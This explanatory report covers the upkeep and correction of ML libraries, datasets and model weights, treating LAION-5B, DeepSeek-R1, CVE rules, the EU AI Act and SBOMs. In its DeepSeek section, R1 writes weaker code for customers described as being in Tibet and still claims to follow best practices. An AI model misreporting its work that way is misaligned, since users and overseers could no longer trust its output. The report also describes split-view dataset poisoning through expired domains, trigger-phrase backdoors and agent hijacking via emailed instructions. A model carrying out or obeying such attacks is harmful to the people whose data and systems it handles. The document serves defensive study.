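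Flaws also take a long time to be disclosed. Liu and colleagues collected 890 vulnerabilities in the packages and found a median of 56.2 months (nearly five years) between the first affected release and public disclosure. This doesn't measure repair time, since owners had already repaired 68.9% of the flaws by the disclosure date. They repaired another 28% afterwards, with a median wait of 25 days, and never repaired the remaining 3.1%, which were mostly in less popular packages. Three packages account for 71% of the 890 vulnerabilities, and TensorFlow accounts for most of the 2021 peak, so the 56.2-month median may not apply well to a small library or a model server.

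This is still a reason to distrust a lack of reported flaws. TorchServe's last release was just over two years old in December 2026. If its remaining flaws take anywhere near as long to surface, most of them will become public after its owners have stopped maintaining it.

The exact version pins that Liu and colleagues list as vulnerable include Transformers 4.28.1, in the repository for StarCoder, a model that writes code. lxyuan's model card lists the same version among the software used for training. Pluto Security says that version is too old to have the 2026 flaw, but an engineer who copies either setup exactly installs the older flaws that Hugging Face has since fixed.

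## LAION-5B and other public datasets that decay after release

Unlike a pinned library, which stays as its maintainers released it, some public datasets change after release because they link to files that other people control. The best-known example is LAION-5B, which LAION, a German non-profit research organisation, published in 2022 for training models that connect images with text. LAION (2023) describes it as more than 5.85 billion entries that contain links but no images. Each entry gives the address of a picture on the public web and the short text that the web page attached to it. LAION took the entries from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and filtered them.

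LAION-5B is a list of links to pictures, so anyone who trains on it has to download the pictures from the original websites. Two companies that use the list a year apart get different training data, because in the meantime some site owners have deleted pictures, redesigned their pages or let their domain names lapse. The list is easy to copy, and nobody knows everyone who has a copy. LAION said at the outset that the list was not a finished product, and that preparing it for widespread use was too much work for one research paper.

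### What Stanford found

On 19 December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied the abuse of online services, reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel, the group's chief technologist, led the study and describes it in detail in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). According to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view any abuse content. They mainly used tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which compares a picture's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. They reported the matches to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada, and the Canadian one confirmed them where it could.

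News reports give different totals because they count different things. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) gives more than 3,000 suspected instances. The number people usually quote, 1,008, covers only the links that Thiel had validated and that still worked in December 2023, according to LAION (2024).

LAION took the dataset down the same day and urged everyone who had it to delete it or remove the suspect links. It complained that it had heard of the report from Bloomberg one day before publication, although by its account the Stanford group had known of the problem for weeks or months. It argued that the researchers should have warned it privately first, as is usual with security flaws.

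The complaint has some merit, since an earlier warning would have let LAION withdraw the list sooner. But a private warning mainly gives a vendor time to write a patch, and in this case the most urgent repair was deleting the pictures, which was up to the websites that hosted them. Stanford's researchers had sent the addresses to organisations that work on such removals. LAION's leaders had also already acknowledged in public chats that the list might link to such pictures, 404 Media reported.

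### How LAION cleaned the list

LAION could not safely open the pictures to check them, because viewing them might be illegal. But it had calculated a hash (fingerprint) of each picture in early 2023 for a different purpose, and child-protection organisations keep hashes of known abuse images. LAION could therefore compare the two sets of hashes and delete every matching entry from its dataset.

| Who supplied the hashes | Hashes | Matches in LAION-5B |
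|---|---|---|
| Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| David Thiel, Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 |

These matches add up to 2,861, but LAION gives the total as 2,236 links. The matches probably overlap, since Thiel had worked with the Canadian organisation's data. All 1,008 of Stanford's validated links are among the 2,236, and LAION thinks most of the other 1,228 were already dead.

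The true number of links to such material could be higher than the 2,236 that LAION calls an upper bound, and LAION's comparison can't show how much higher. The bound applies only to pictures that were on those lists in July 2024, so it leaves out any that nobody had reported. The hashes LAION used also change completely if a website resizes or re-compresses a picture, whereas PhotoDNA can recognise many altered copies.

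If LAION had removed only the 2,236 links to suspected abuse images from LAION-5B, anyone with an old copy could have found those links by comparing the two lists. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of other entries, using its software's scores for how likely each picture was to be sexual. It released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 in two versions. The "research" version leaves out about 1.1% of the original entries, and the "research-safe" version about 3%.

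LAION lists the size of Re-LAION-5B as 5,526,641,167 entries. The removal percentages it gives would leave at least 100 million more in either version, so the total and the percentages must be based on different starting counts. LAION also removed 399 links to pictures that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might reveal private information about children.

### What nobody could recall

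An advantage of publishing a dataset as a list of links instead of files is that when a website deletes a picture, nobody can download it from that address afterwards, even with an old copy of the list.

But people who downloaded the pictures earlier still have them. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset certainly had abuse material unless they had taken extraordinary measures. LAION's remedy is for them to compare their copy with Re-LAION-5B and delete every entry missing from the new list. The comparison is safe to run because the illegal pictures stay hidden among millions of ordinary ones. However, it only helps if people hear about it and do it. The Stanford Internet Observatory points out that no central authority hosts the pictures, so none can withdraw them.

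LAION stressed that links to suspected child sexual abuse images made up only 0.000038% of the dataset. The small share is relevant to how much a model could have learned from the images, but less relevant to a laboratory that still stores them, because possessing even one is a crime in many countries.

Models trained on the data were even harder to deal with. The Stanford report recommended that developers retire image generators trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them where feasible. Thiel told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-weight image generator, particularly versions that lacked safeguards and were often used to make abusive images. By September 2024, Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over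 CSAM* (2024). The removal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded, and removing what a model has learned normally requires retraining it.

### Buying the addresses

LAION already had the hashes in 2024 because of an earlier warning about a different danger. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, published by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues in early 2023, pointed out that an attacker could take over some of the web addresses in a dataset of links.

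An attacker can poison the dataset without breaking into anything, by buying expired domains that its links point to. If a photographer stops paying for the domain that hosted her pictures, the registrar puts the name back on sale. An attacker can buy it and set up a server that returns new pictures at the old addresses. Everyone who then downloads the dataset gets the attacker's pictures paired with the original captions. Carlini and colleagues called this "split-view" poisoning, because the publisher who compiled the list and the person who later downloads the pictures see different things at the same address. An attacker who claims a deleted Hugging Face account exploits the same gap, but LAION does not control the domains in its list and could not have reserved them.

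The attack was cheap because the attacker could choose which domains to buy, and some hosted many pictures. Carlini and colleagues calculated that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 pictures), an earlier and smaller LAION dataset, or of COYO-700M, a similar one. In 2021 Carlini and Andreas Terzis had found that poisoning this share of a dataset could be enough to make a model misclassify pictures that carried a small added patch. They planted 300 poisoned pictures in a dataset of three million.

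More recent work suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

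If that holds for other models, adding clean data to a dataset doesn't make poisoning less effective. An attacker with 250 pages could do as much harm in a collection of a billion pages as in one of a million. But the study tested a simple, harmless behaviour in text models. An attacker who wanted a model to write subtly insecure code, or to misread particular pictures, might need many more examples.

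### What a hash check catches, and what it throws away

To defend against split-view poisoning, the publisher records a hash of each file when compiling the list, and the person downloading recomputes the hash and rejects any file whose hash differs. With MD5, one of the functions LAION used, changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the hash from 5d41402a to 8b1a9953.

Suppose Larkfield wants its assistant to recognise photos of damaged goods. It finds a list of 10,000 suitable links, with hashes, published in 2022, and an engineer downloads the pictures in 2026. The numbers below are invented.

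| What has happened to the picture since 2022 | Links | Without a hash check | With a hash check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7,400 | Kept | Kept |
| The website resized or re-compressed it | 900 | Kept | Discarded |
| The website put a logo or another picture there | 180 | Kept | Discarded |
| A new owner of the domain supplies a poisoned picture | 20 | Kept | Discarded |
| The link is dead | 1,500 | Nothing arrives | Nothing arrives |

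Without the check, Larkfield trains on 8,500 pictures, including 20 poisoned ones. The check removes all 20 and leaves 7,400 pictures, but it also discards 900 good ones because it can't distinguish a smaller copy of a photo from a different photo.

The check also removes files unevenly. If one large shop re-compressed all its pictures, the check would remove every one of them, and the classifier might then do badly on the kinds of goods that shop sells. An engineer could examine the 1,100 rejected files and restore the good ones, but with a list of billions of entries, somebody would have to accept the loss or use a looser comparison, which an attacker might get around.

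A hash check only shows that a file hasn't changed since somebody recorded its hash. The abuse images in LAION-5B were already there when LAION calculated its hashes, so they would have passed. So would a poisoned picture that an attacker had planted before the publisher recorded its hash. With MD5, an attacker can also create a harmless picture and a harmful one that share the same hash, publish the first and swap in the second later. Newer functions such as SHA-256 have no known weakness of this kind.

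LAION now relies on hash checks, and says its 2023 hashes keep unknown pictures out when people assemble training data from Re-LAION-5B. That is true if they compare their downloads with the hashes, but a publisher can't make them do so.

### Withdrawn datasets that stay in use

LAION withdrew its dataset, explained why and published a replacement. Other publishers have withdrawn datasets with much less effect. Ciston's (2023) guide to working with machine-learning datasets describes a study by Luccioni, Corry and colleagues that traced six popular datasets after their publishers had withdrawn them or advised against using them. The reasons included privacy violations, offensive language and images, and a lack of consent from the people in the data. All six stayed in use. The publishers had often not communicated these decisions clearly enough to deter people, and some of the data survived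 inside other datasets.

Users may miss even a clear warning. MIT withdrew Tiny Images, a collection of millions of small pictures, in 2020 because of offensive labels. According to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), the dataset's page on Papers with Code, a site that catalogued machine-learning research, carried a notice telling people not to use the dataset. A researcher who already had the files had no reason to visit that page, and the site closed in 2025. The paper also notes that withdrawn datasets keep appearing in peer-reviewed papers.

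Ordinary errors in a dataset are also hard to correct. Students and researchers had used Iris, a small table of flower measurements for testing classifiers, for years before anyone noticed that several versions with different measurements were circulating. The versions had no numbers, so people used them interchangeably.

Collections of scientific papers used to train language models also go out of date. When a journal retracts a paper, it marks its own copy, but the copies in these collections stay unchanged. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched peS2o, one such collection, for health and biology papers retracted before December 2022. It found about 8,831 of 18,553 (48%). For 115 of 145 papers it examined more closely (79%), nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. The search matched papers by title and year, and its first accuracy check failed,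 so the totals are approximate.

Scientists also keep using papers after they are retracted. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* sampled 400 retracted papers at random and found that 212 had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. Some of those works may have cited a paper to criticise it, but of the 24 citations that the study confirmed by reading, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the paper's results.

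Luccioni, Corry and colleagues proposed a standard procedure for withdrawing a dataset. The publisher would state the reasons, give a timetable, plan for the effects on users, allow appeals and decide who may still have access, for example for legal or historical research. Conferences would ask authors to confirm that they had not used a withdrawn version. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has a page on deprecated datasets that cites the proposal. This check can reach academics who want to publish, but not a company like Larkfield, which never submits its classifier to a conference.

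Companies that use a public dataset can be sued over it even if another company assembled it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all faced lawsuits over their use of Diversity in Faces, a dataset of photographs that IBM had assembled and released.

### Who looks after a dataset

Most datasets decay less visibly than LAION-5B, by becoming unavailable. Švábenský, Flanagan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics*, examined 1,125 papers from three conferences on the use of data in education. They also followed up a 2020 survey and found that four of its 13 dataset addresses no longer worked. Many authors had offered to send their data on request, so the researchers wrote to them and sent a reminder after 15 days. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, similarly checked datasets for systems that suggest films,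 products and other items.

| Survey | What the researchers tried | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Švábenský and colleagues | 13 addresses from a 2020 survey | 4 (31%) |
| Švábenský and colleagues | 35 datasets that authors offered on request | 17 (49%) |
| Mancino and colleagues | 186 dataset links | 23 (12%) |

The percentages are a poor guide to public datasets in general, because these surveys cover datasets that researchers had used in published work and 13 addresses is a very small sample. Of the 17 failed requests, 12 got no answer, three got a refusal, one took more than a month, and one failed because none of the authors' email addresses still worked. Someone who found a serious labelling error in those datasets would have had the same difficulty reporting it.

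A dataset link that leads to the wrong site is more dangerous than a broken one. Švábenský and colleagues found one author who had hosted a dataset on a domain and let the registration expire. An unrelated company then bought the domain and used it to promote online gambling. The researchers traced this history through old copies of the page in the Internet Archive. The company had no interest in the dataset, but a malicious buyer could have posted an altered file under the same name, and readers who followed the link in the paper would have downloaded it. That attack would replace the whole dataset, whereas Carlini's would replace a small part.

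Maintaining a dataset takes both infrastructure and labour. In *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found 647 papers since 2012 that introduced new driving datasets. They describe how download links break, hosting expires, documentation goes out of date and the accompanying code stops running with current software. Someone also has to correct wrong labels. This work falls almost entirely on the datasets' creators, which Yoo and colleagues call "unrealistic as students graduate, researchers move on, and grants end". Theirs is a position paper, based more on experience than on measurement, but the unanswered emails in the education survey support its argument.

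Researchers also get little reward for maintaining old datasets. A new dataset can bring them a publication and citations, but correcting a label brings neither. Švábenský and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of about 6,000 researchers in which 60% felt they got too little recognition for sharing data and almost 75% had never received support in publishing it. A doctoral student who spends a month correcting an old dataset has a month less for the thesis, and a later employer has no reason to pay for the work.

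Better storage solves part of the problem. Švábenský and colleagues recommend Zenodo, an archive that runs on infrastructure at CERN, the European physics laboratory. It tracks versions and gives each dataset a permanent identifier, so the address survives when the author changes jobs or lets a domain lapse. They also consider Hugging Face suitable, but advise against authors' personal websites, which often did not last. Large hosts have security problems too, and the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face exploited the way the site processes datasets.

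The two doctoral students whose messages Larkfield used could have uploaded their dataset to Zenodo in an afternoon. It would still be available, with the wrong labels on the messages about overheating appliances. To correct them, someone would have to reread the messages and decide what each label should have been, and Zenodo doesn't employ anyone to do that.

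## DeepSeek-R1: when the defect is in the weights

A fault that a model has learned can't be corrected by changing a single entry, as a wrong label in a dataset can. DeepSeek-R1 is an example of such a fault turning up after release. The Chinese company DeepSeek published it on 20 January 2025 as an open-weight model. It has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek also published smaller models under the R1 name, which it made by distillation from the full R1. Later that year two organisations reported faults in what R1 had learned, and a scanner for unsafe model files would have found neither.

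### Hidden instructions in an email

Companies often use models as agents by giving them tools such as access to a mailbox. Suppose Larkfield built an agent on R1 to read shoppers' emails and look up their orders. An attacker could email the agent and tell it to forward the customer list to another address. The agent should only read the email, but the model receives Larkfield's instructions and the attacker's as one stream of text, so it may follow the attacker's instead. Security researchers call this agent hijacking.

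The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested how easily AI agents can be hijacked. It compared R1, the updated R1-0528 and the later DeepSeek V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

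CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, a way of phrasing a request to get past a model's training to refuse. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

The factor of 12 is less informative than the 94% because it doesn't show R1-0528's own rate, which could be modest or close to 100%. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the factor implies only that attacks succeeded against the American models in about 8% of cases or fewer. The result also depends on which attacks the testers try. NIST had earlier found that an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks well but was much weaker against new ones written specifically for it. In its 2026 assessment of another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, NIST selected the best of 31 public attacks for each model, which is closer to what a determined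 attacker would do.

Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the vendors' services. The results therefore apply to what Larkfield would download, but not to a finished product, whose filters and restricted permissions might stop a hijacked agent from doing harm.

The evaluation was also political. NIST's announcement quotes the US Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But anyone can download R1-0528 and repeat the tests, and Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in the model, reached a similar view. Its *DeepSeek R1 0528*, a description for cloud customers, reports that Microsoft and outside researchers had found R1 "less aligned", meaning less well trained to behave as people intend.

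### Weaker code for customers in Tibet

CrowdStrike, an American security company, found a fault that a user could trigger by accident. Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks for *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) and varied the description of the customer in the model's standing instructions, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks. With 121 variations and five attempts at each task, every model received 30,250 prompts. Another language model then scored each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

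R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without such a description, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. In one example, R1 wrote sound payment code until the researchers added that the customer was a financial institution in Tibet. It then put secret values directly into the program and produced invalid code, but still told the user that it had followed "PayPal's best practices".

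R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, it planned a full answer in its reasoning and then declined in a single sentence. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights without an external filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

The Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. Each variation produced 250 programs, so 27.2% means 68 were vulnerable, compared with about 48 in a baseline group of the same size. By a simple calculation, chance alone would produce a gap that large in about three of every hundred comparisons, and CrowdStrike made more than a hundred. The stronger evidence is that all the triggers CrowdStrike names concern subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

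The scoring adds some uncertainty. CrowdStrike checked the judging model against a human on 85 responses and found it 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Random mistakes would mostly make a real difference look smaller, but a judge biased against code mentioning Tibet could create a false one.

The published comparison covers two unnamed open-weight models from Western companies, with 70 and 120 billion parameters, and one distilled R1. CrowdStrike chose mostly triggers that might matter to a Chinese developer, so the test can't rule out that the Western models have weak spots on other subjects. It also can't show the cause. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately taught R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese content rules may have given it negative associations with certain names, which affected the code it wrote. Only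 DeepSeek has the training records that could confirm this.

The distilled model often showed the bias more strongly than R1 did. It began as one of Meta's Llama models, which DeepSeek then trained on R1's answers, so it contains none of R1's weights. If it got the bias from R1, the bias must have passed through the answers.

### What a corrected release can reach

To repair either fault, DeepSeek would have to collect examples of the bad behaviour, pair them with the responses it wanted and train R1 further, then check that the fault had gone and nothing else had broken. Customers of its own service would get the repaired model automatically. DeepSeek's *Change Log* records that on 28 May 2025 it replaced R1 with R1-0528 under the same service name, and in August it replaced that with V3.1. DeepSeek presented these as upgrades in reasoning, accuracy and tool use, and the entries don't mention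 hijacking or insecure code.

People who downloaded R1 in January 2025 still have that version of the weights. DeepSeek can publish a better file, but it can't replace those copies or tell everyone who has one about the update. Many people have copies, and NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing sites had grown nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

Correcting derivative models is even harder. Anyone who compressed R1 to run on cheaper hardware has to compress the corrected version too. A company that fine-tuned R1 has to repeat the fine-tuning, and may no longer have the data. The developer of a distilled model has to generate new answers with the corrected R1 and train on them. All of these developers also have to hear about the correction and decide that it is worth the computing bill.

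Operators can add some defences outside the model. In November 2026 DeepSeek began offering customers of its service an optional check on the model's inputs and outputs, but people who run the weights themselves have to build their own. Such a check might catch an email that tries to hijack an agent, but it is much less likely to detect that a program is slightly less secure than it would have been for another customer. Developers can run a security scanner over the code, which is sensible anyway because 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable without any trigger.

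### Microsoft's retrained R1

Because the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can attempt a repair. Microsoft published one, MAI-DS-R1, in April 2025, months before the two tests. Microsoft mainly wanted to make R1 answer questions on subjects blocked for political reasons and to reduce harmful output.

Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues trained R1 on about 350,000 examples about blocked subjects. They turned keywords into questions, translated these into several languages and used R1 and Microsoft's internal models to write the answers. They added 110,000 examples from the public dataset Tulu 3 to teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

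They then tested it on 3,300 prompts about blocked subjects in 11 languages. MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3%, 2.2 times R1's rate. R1-1776, a version the search company Perplexity had already retrained for a similar purpose, answered 99.1%. On 320 prompts from HarmBench, a public test of harmful requests, MAI-DS-R1 produced harmful content less than half as often as R1. It also kept R1's scores on general reasoning tests.

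Microsoft ran these tests itself and used one of its own language models to grade the quality of the answers. Still, the results suggest that retraining can change a specific behavior without much general loss. It can also cause unintended damage. According to Microsoft's model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, Perplexity's version got significantly worse at a set of math problems in Chinese.

Microsoft's evaluation covered neither hijacking nor the security of generated code, and the card warns that R1's earlier limitations remain, "including security considerations". It is unclear whether MAI-DS-R1 has the bias that CrowdStrike found. Microsoft's Azure catalogue states that R1 generated the reasoning and answers for the training examples, and CrowdStrike's result for the distilled model suggests that R1's answers can pass on the bias. But training the model to discuss Tibet openly may have weakened the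 bias. Running CrowdStrike's prompts on MAI-DS-R1 would help settle the question.

Developers also disagree about what counts as a repair. *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, includes a news item about DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a Chinese version whose developers made it avoid politically sensitive subjects to comply with regulations. Microsoft had tried to remove this kind of evasion.

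### Who supports R1 now

In August 2025 DeepSeek (2025) told developers by email that "legacy models will be retired" after the move to V3.1. Its change log shows no version of R1 after R1-0528. The log mainly covers the company's service, so the lack of a later version there doesn't prove that DeepSeek has abandoned the weights. But the company has responded to R1's weaknesses with new models rather than repaired copies of R1.

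Hosting companies have been withdrawing R1 too. The dates below come from the log, Microsoft's retirement schedule for its Azure cloud, and the hosting services Baseten (*Model API Deprecation (DeepSeek R1 0528)*) and OpenRouter (*MAI DS R1*).

| Model | What its publisher did | What hosting services did |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek replaced it in its own service in May 2025 | Azure scheduled its retirement for 13 August 2026 |
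| R1-0528 | DeepSeek replaced it in its own service in August 2025 | Baseten withdrew it from its shared service on 19 December; Azure scheduled its retirement for 13 July 2026 |
| MAI-DS-R1 | Microsoft still lists only version 1 | No host has served it through OpenRouter since 12 December 2025 |

Baseten invites customers who want to keep the old weights to contact it, so the model can keep running privately after its public retirement.

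In a data summary updated on 10 December 2025, Microsoft (2025) names itself as the developer of MAI-DS-R1 and gives a postal address and telephone number, which is more than many publishers of open models provide. A researcher would know where to report a fault, though Microsoft doesn't promise there to retrain the model. Microsoft has since built its own reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. According to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, the company avoided synthetic training data and argues that a model distilled from another company's model inherits from its teacher. That argument is also a reason for caution about MAI-DS-R1, whose training answers came from R1.

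### Whether learned behaviour can get a CVE record

A company still running R1 would benefit if its scanner could flag the model as it flags an old library. The CVE Program's rules may allow this, since they define a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in a product, or as conditions or "behaviors" that allow someone to violate a security policy. An agent that forwards a customer list to a stranger could fit that definition.

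The rules also advise against counting the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" defence as a vulnerability, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective. Training a model to refuse is an imperfect defence, so an occasional jailbreak probably would not qualify. The case for a vulnerability is stronger when a common jailbreak technique works 94% of the time.

CrowdStrike's finding is harder to fit into the CVE system. The weak code R1 writes does no harm until a developer puts it into a product, and the CVE record would then normally name that product.

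People in the CVE Program have also found this difficult. According to January 2025 minutes from the CVE Program (2025), a survey asking its AI working group which cases should get records gave "surprisingly mixed results". By October the group had drafted a playbook covering unsafe model loading and prompt injection (the technique behind agent hijacking), and the program's board was discussing how to publish it.

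Some companies that assign CVE identifiers have since excluded model behaviour. OpenAI (2025) leaves jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses out of its CVE policy and asks people to report them elsewhere. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE record should help users identify and fix a particular problem, and that because any model can be jailbroken, a record for each jailbreak would give them nothing to act on. NVIDIA makes a possible exception for deliberately poisoned weights.

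NVIDIA's argument is convincing for jailbreaks in general but less so for the bias in R1. CrowdStrike tied that bias to a named model and one of its derivatives, and a record could warn people who use them to write code. The exception for deliberate poisoning also depends on intent, which outsiders can rarely establish, and an accidental association could have the same effect on a customer in Tibet as a planted backdoor.

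The records that name DeepSeek's models describe ordinary web flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2025-26210* (2025) covers "DeepSeek R1 through V3.1", but the flaw lets scripts run in a web page connected with the company's chat service. GCVE's *CVE-2025-26210* (2025) lists the flaw as "disputed", and some third parties consider the behaviour intended. MITRE's *CVE-2025-63872* (2025) concerns scripts inside images that V3.2 generates.

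Prompt injection does get records when it works through a particular application. One in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, from August 2026, covers a set of Amazon tools for building agents. A crafted prompt could bypass the step that asks a person for consent and run code on the agent's machine. The record lists version 0.8.5 as the fix, so operators know what to install. The OECD's monitor classes CrowdStrike's finding as an AI incident, but a scanner can't match a news entry to a model file.

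### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. R1 almost certainly qualifies. Providers normally have to document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a provider of a genuinely open model can skip most of the documentation, but not the copyright policy or the summary.

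That exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must assess and mitigate the risks, which comes closest to a duty to repair. But the Act doesn't require them to keep correcting every version they have released, and they could instead reduce the risk in a newer version.

According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the guidelines treat a provider's later development of the same large pre-training run as part of one model's lifecycle. R1 and R1-0528 may therefore legally be one model, though a company that downloaded R1 doesn't automatically have R1-0528. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but for open weights this could only stop the official downloads.

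A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. The guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

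Microsoft's retraining of R1 probably took far less computation than even the lower threshold of about 3.3 × 10²² operations. Microsoft doesn't give the length of its 460,000 examples, but at a guess of 2,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), they would total 920 million tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so one pass through the examples with 671 billion parameters would need about 3.7 × 10²¹ operations, a ninth of the threshold. The true figure is probably lower still, because R1 uses only some of its parameters for each token.

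The test measures computing, which is a weak indicator of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. A few hundred thousand examples were enough to change what R1 would discuss, and a much smaller set could introduce a new fault. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Orrick, even a modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for its modification, so it would not have to repair a fault it inherited.

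Fine-tuning one of the distilled R1 models on a few thousand customer messages would leave Larkfield far below the threshold. DeepSeek would remain the provider unless it had clearly excluded use in the EU. In that case, Larkfield could become the provider by building the model into a product sold there. Either way, these rules would not require anyone to correct the weights. Larkfield's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act are separate.

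## The software bill of materials: naming the supplier of a model or dataset

If DeepSeek published corrected weights for R1, a shop that had bought a product built on R1 would benefit only if somebody knew that the product contained R1. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product, with the supplier and version of each. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner agencies, compares it to a list of ingredients. When a researcher publishes a flaw, a company can search the SBOMs of the products it uses for the affected component instead of writing to every vendor.

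The company also needs to know whom to ask for a repair, so the supplier field matters. The field works well when the supplier is a business with a security team. For parts of an AI product, the field may list someone who has left, or nobody may know what name to enter.

### From "supplier" to "producer"

The US government first set minimum contents for a software bill of materials in July 2021, after a presidential order on cybersecurity. The US Department of Commerce's *The Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) has seven fields. CISA's revision of 29 July 2026, which replaced it, has 17.

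| What the field describes | Fields in 2021 | Fields added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Each component | Supplier name, component name, version, other unique identifiers, dependency relationship | Hash value, hash algorithm, licence |
| The list itself | Author, time of creation | Author's signature, version of the list, name and version of the data format, name and version of the tool, stage of development at which the author made the list |

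The US Department of Commerce said in 2021 that the version number should come from the supplier because that party has "the ultimate responsibility for tracking and maintaining the software in question". This fairly describes a company that sells software, but people who publish a free library have normally made no such promise. CISA's later definition of the version field omits this remark, and CISA writes only that the name of a component's maker can help people find a contact for security concerns.

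CISA also renamed "supplier name" to "component producer", because the old name had proved "ambiguous in practice, particularly around distributors of software". Someone filling in the old field for Larkfield's base model, for example, could reasonably have entered Hugging Face, which delivered the file, instead of the research group that trained it. CISA did not change the definition, which is an entity that "creates, defines, and identifies components". CISA (2025) had called the field "software producer" in a draft the previous August. The agency accepts that some ambiguity will remain until people agree on how to identify the makers of software.

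The new name makes it clearer who made a component, but a list with only that field doesn't show who delivered it. When software is abandoned, the distributor may be the only party still fixing it. In 2023 Amazon put TorchServe's fixes into its own container images, so its customers could get them from Amazon. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, proposes separate fields for a model's supplier, from whom the user obtained it, and its origin, the organisation that created it. Neither field records whether anyone still maintains the model.

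### Fields for models and datasets

CISA's minimum applies to AI software but adds no fields for it. Whoever writes the list may also leave out files that contain no code, such as a Safetensors file, which holds only numbers. Larkfield could therefore produce a list that seems to meet the minimum because it names the server and all its libraries, even though it names neither the base model nor the dataset.

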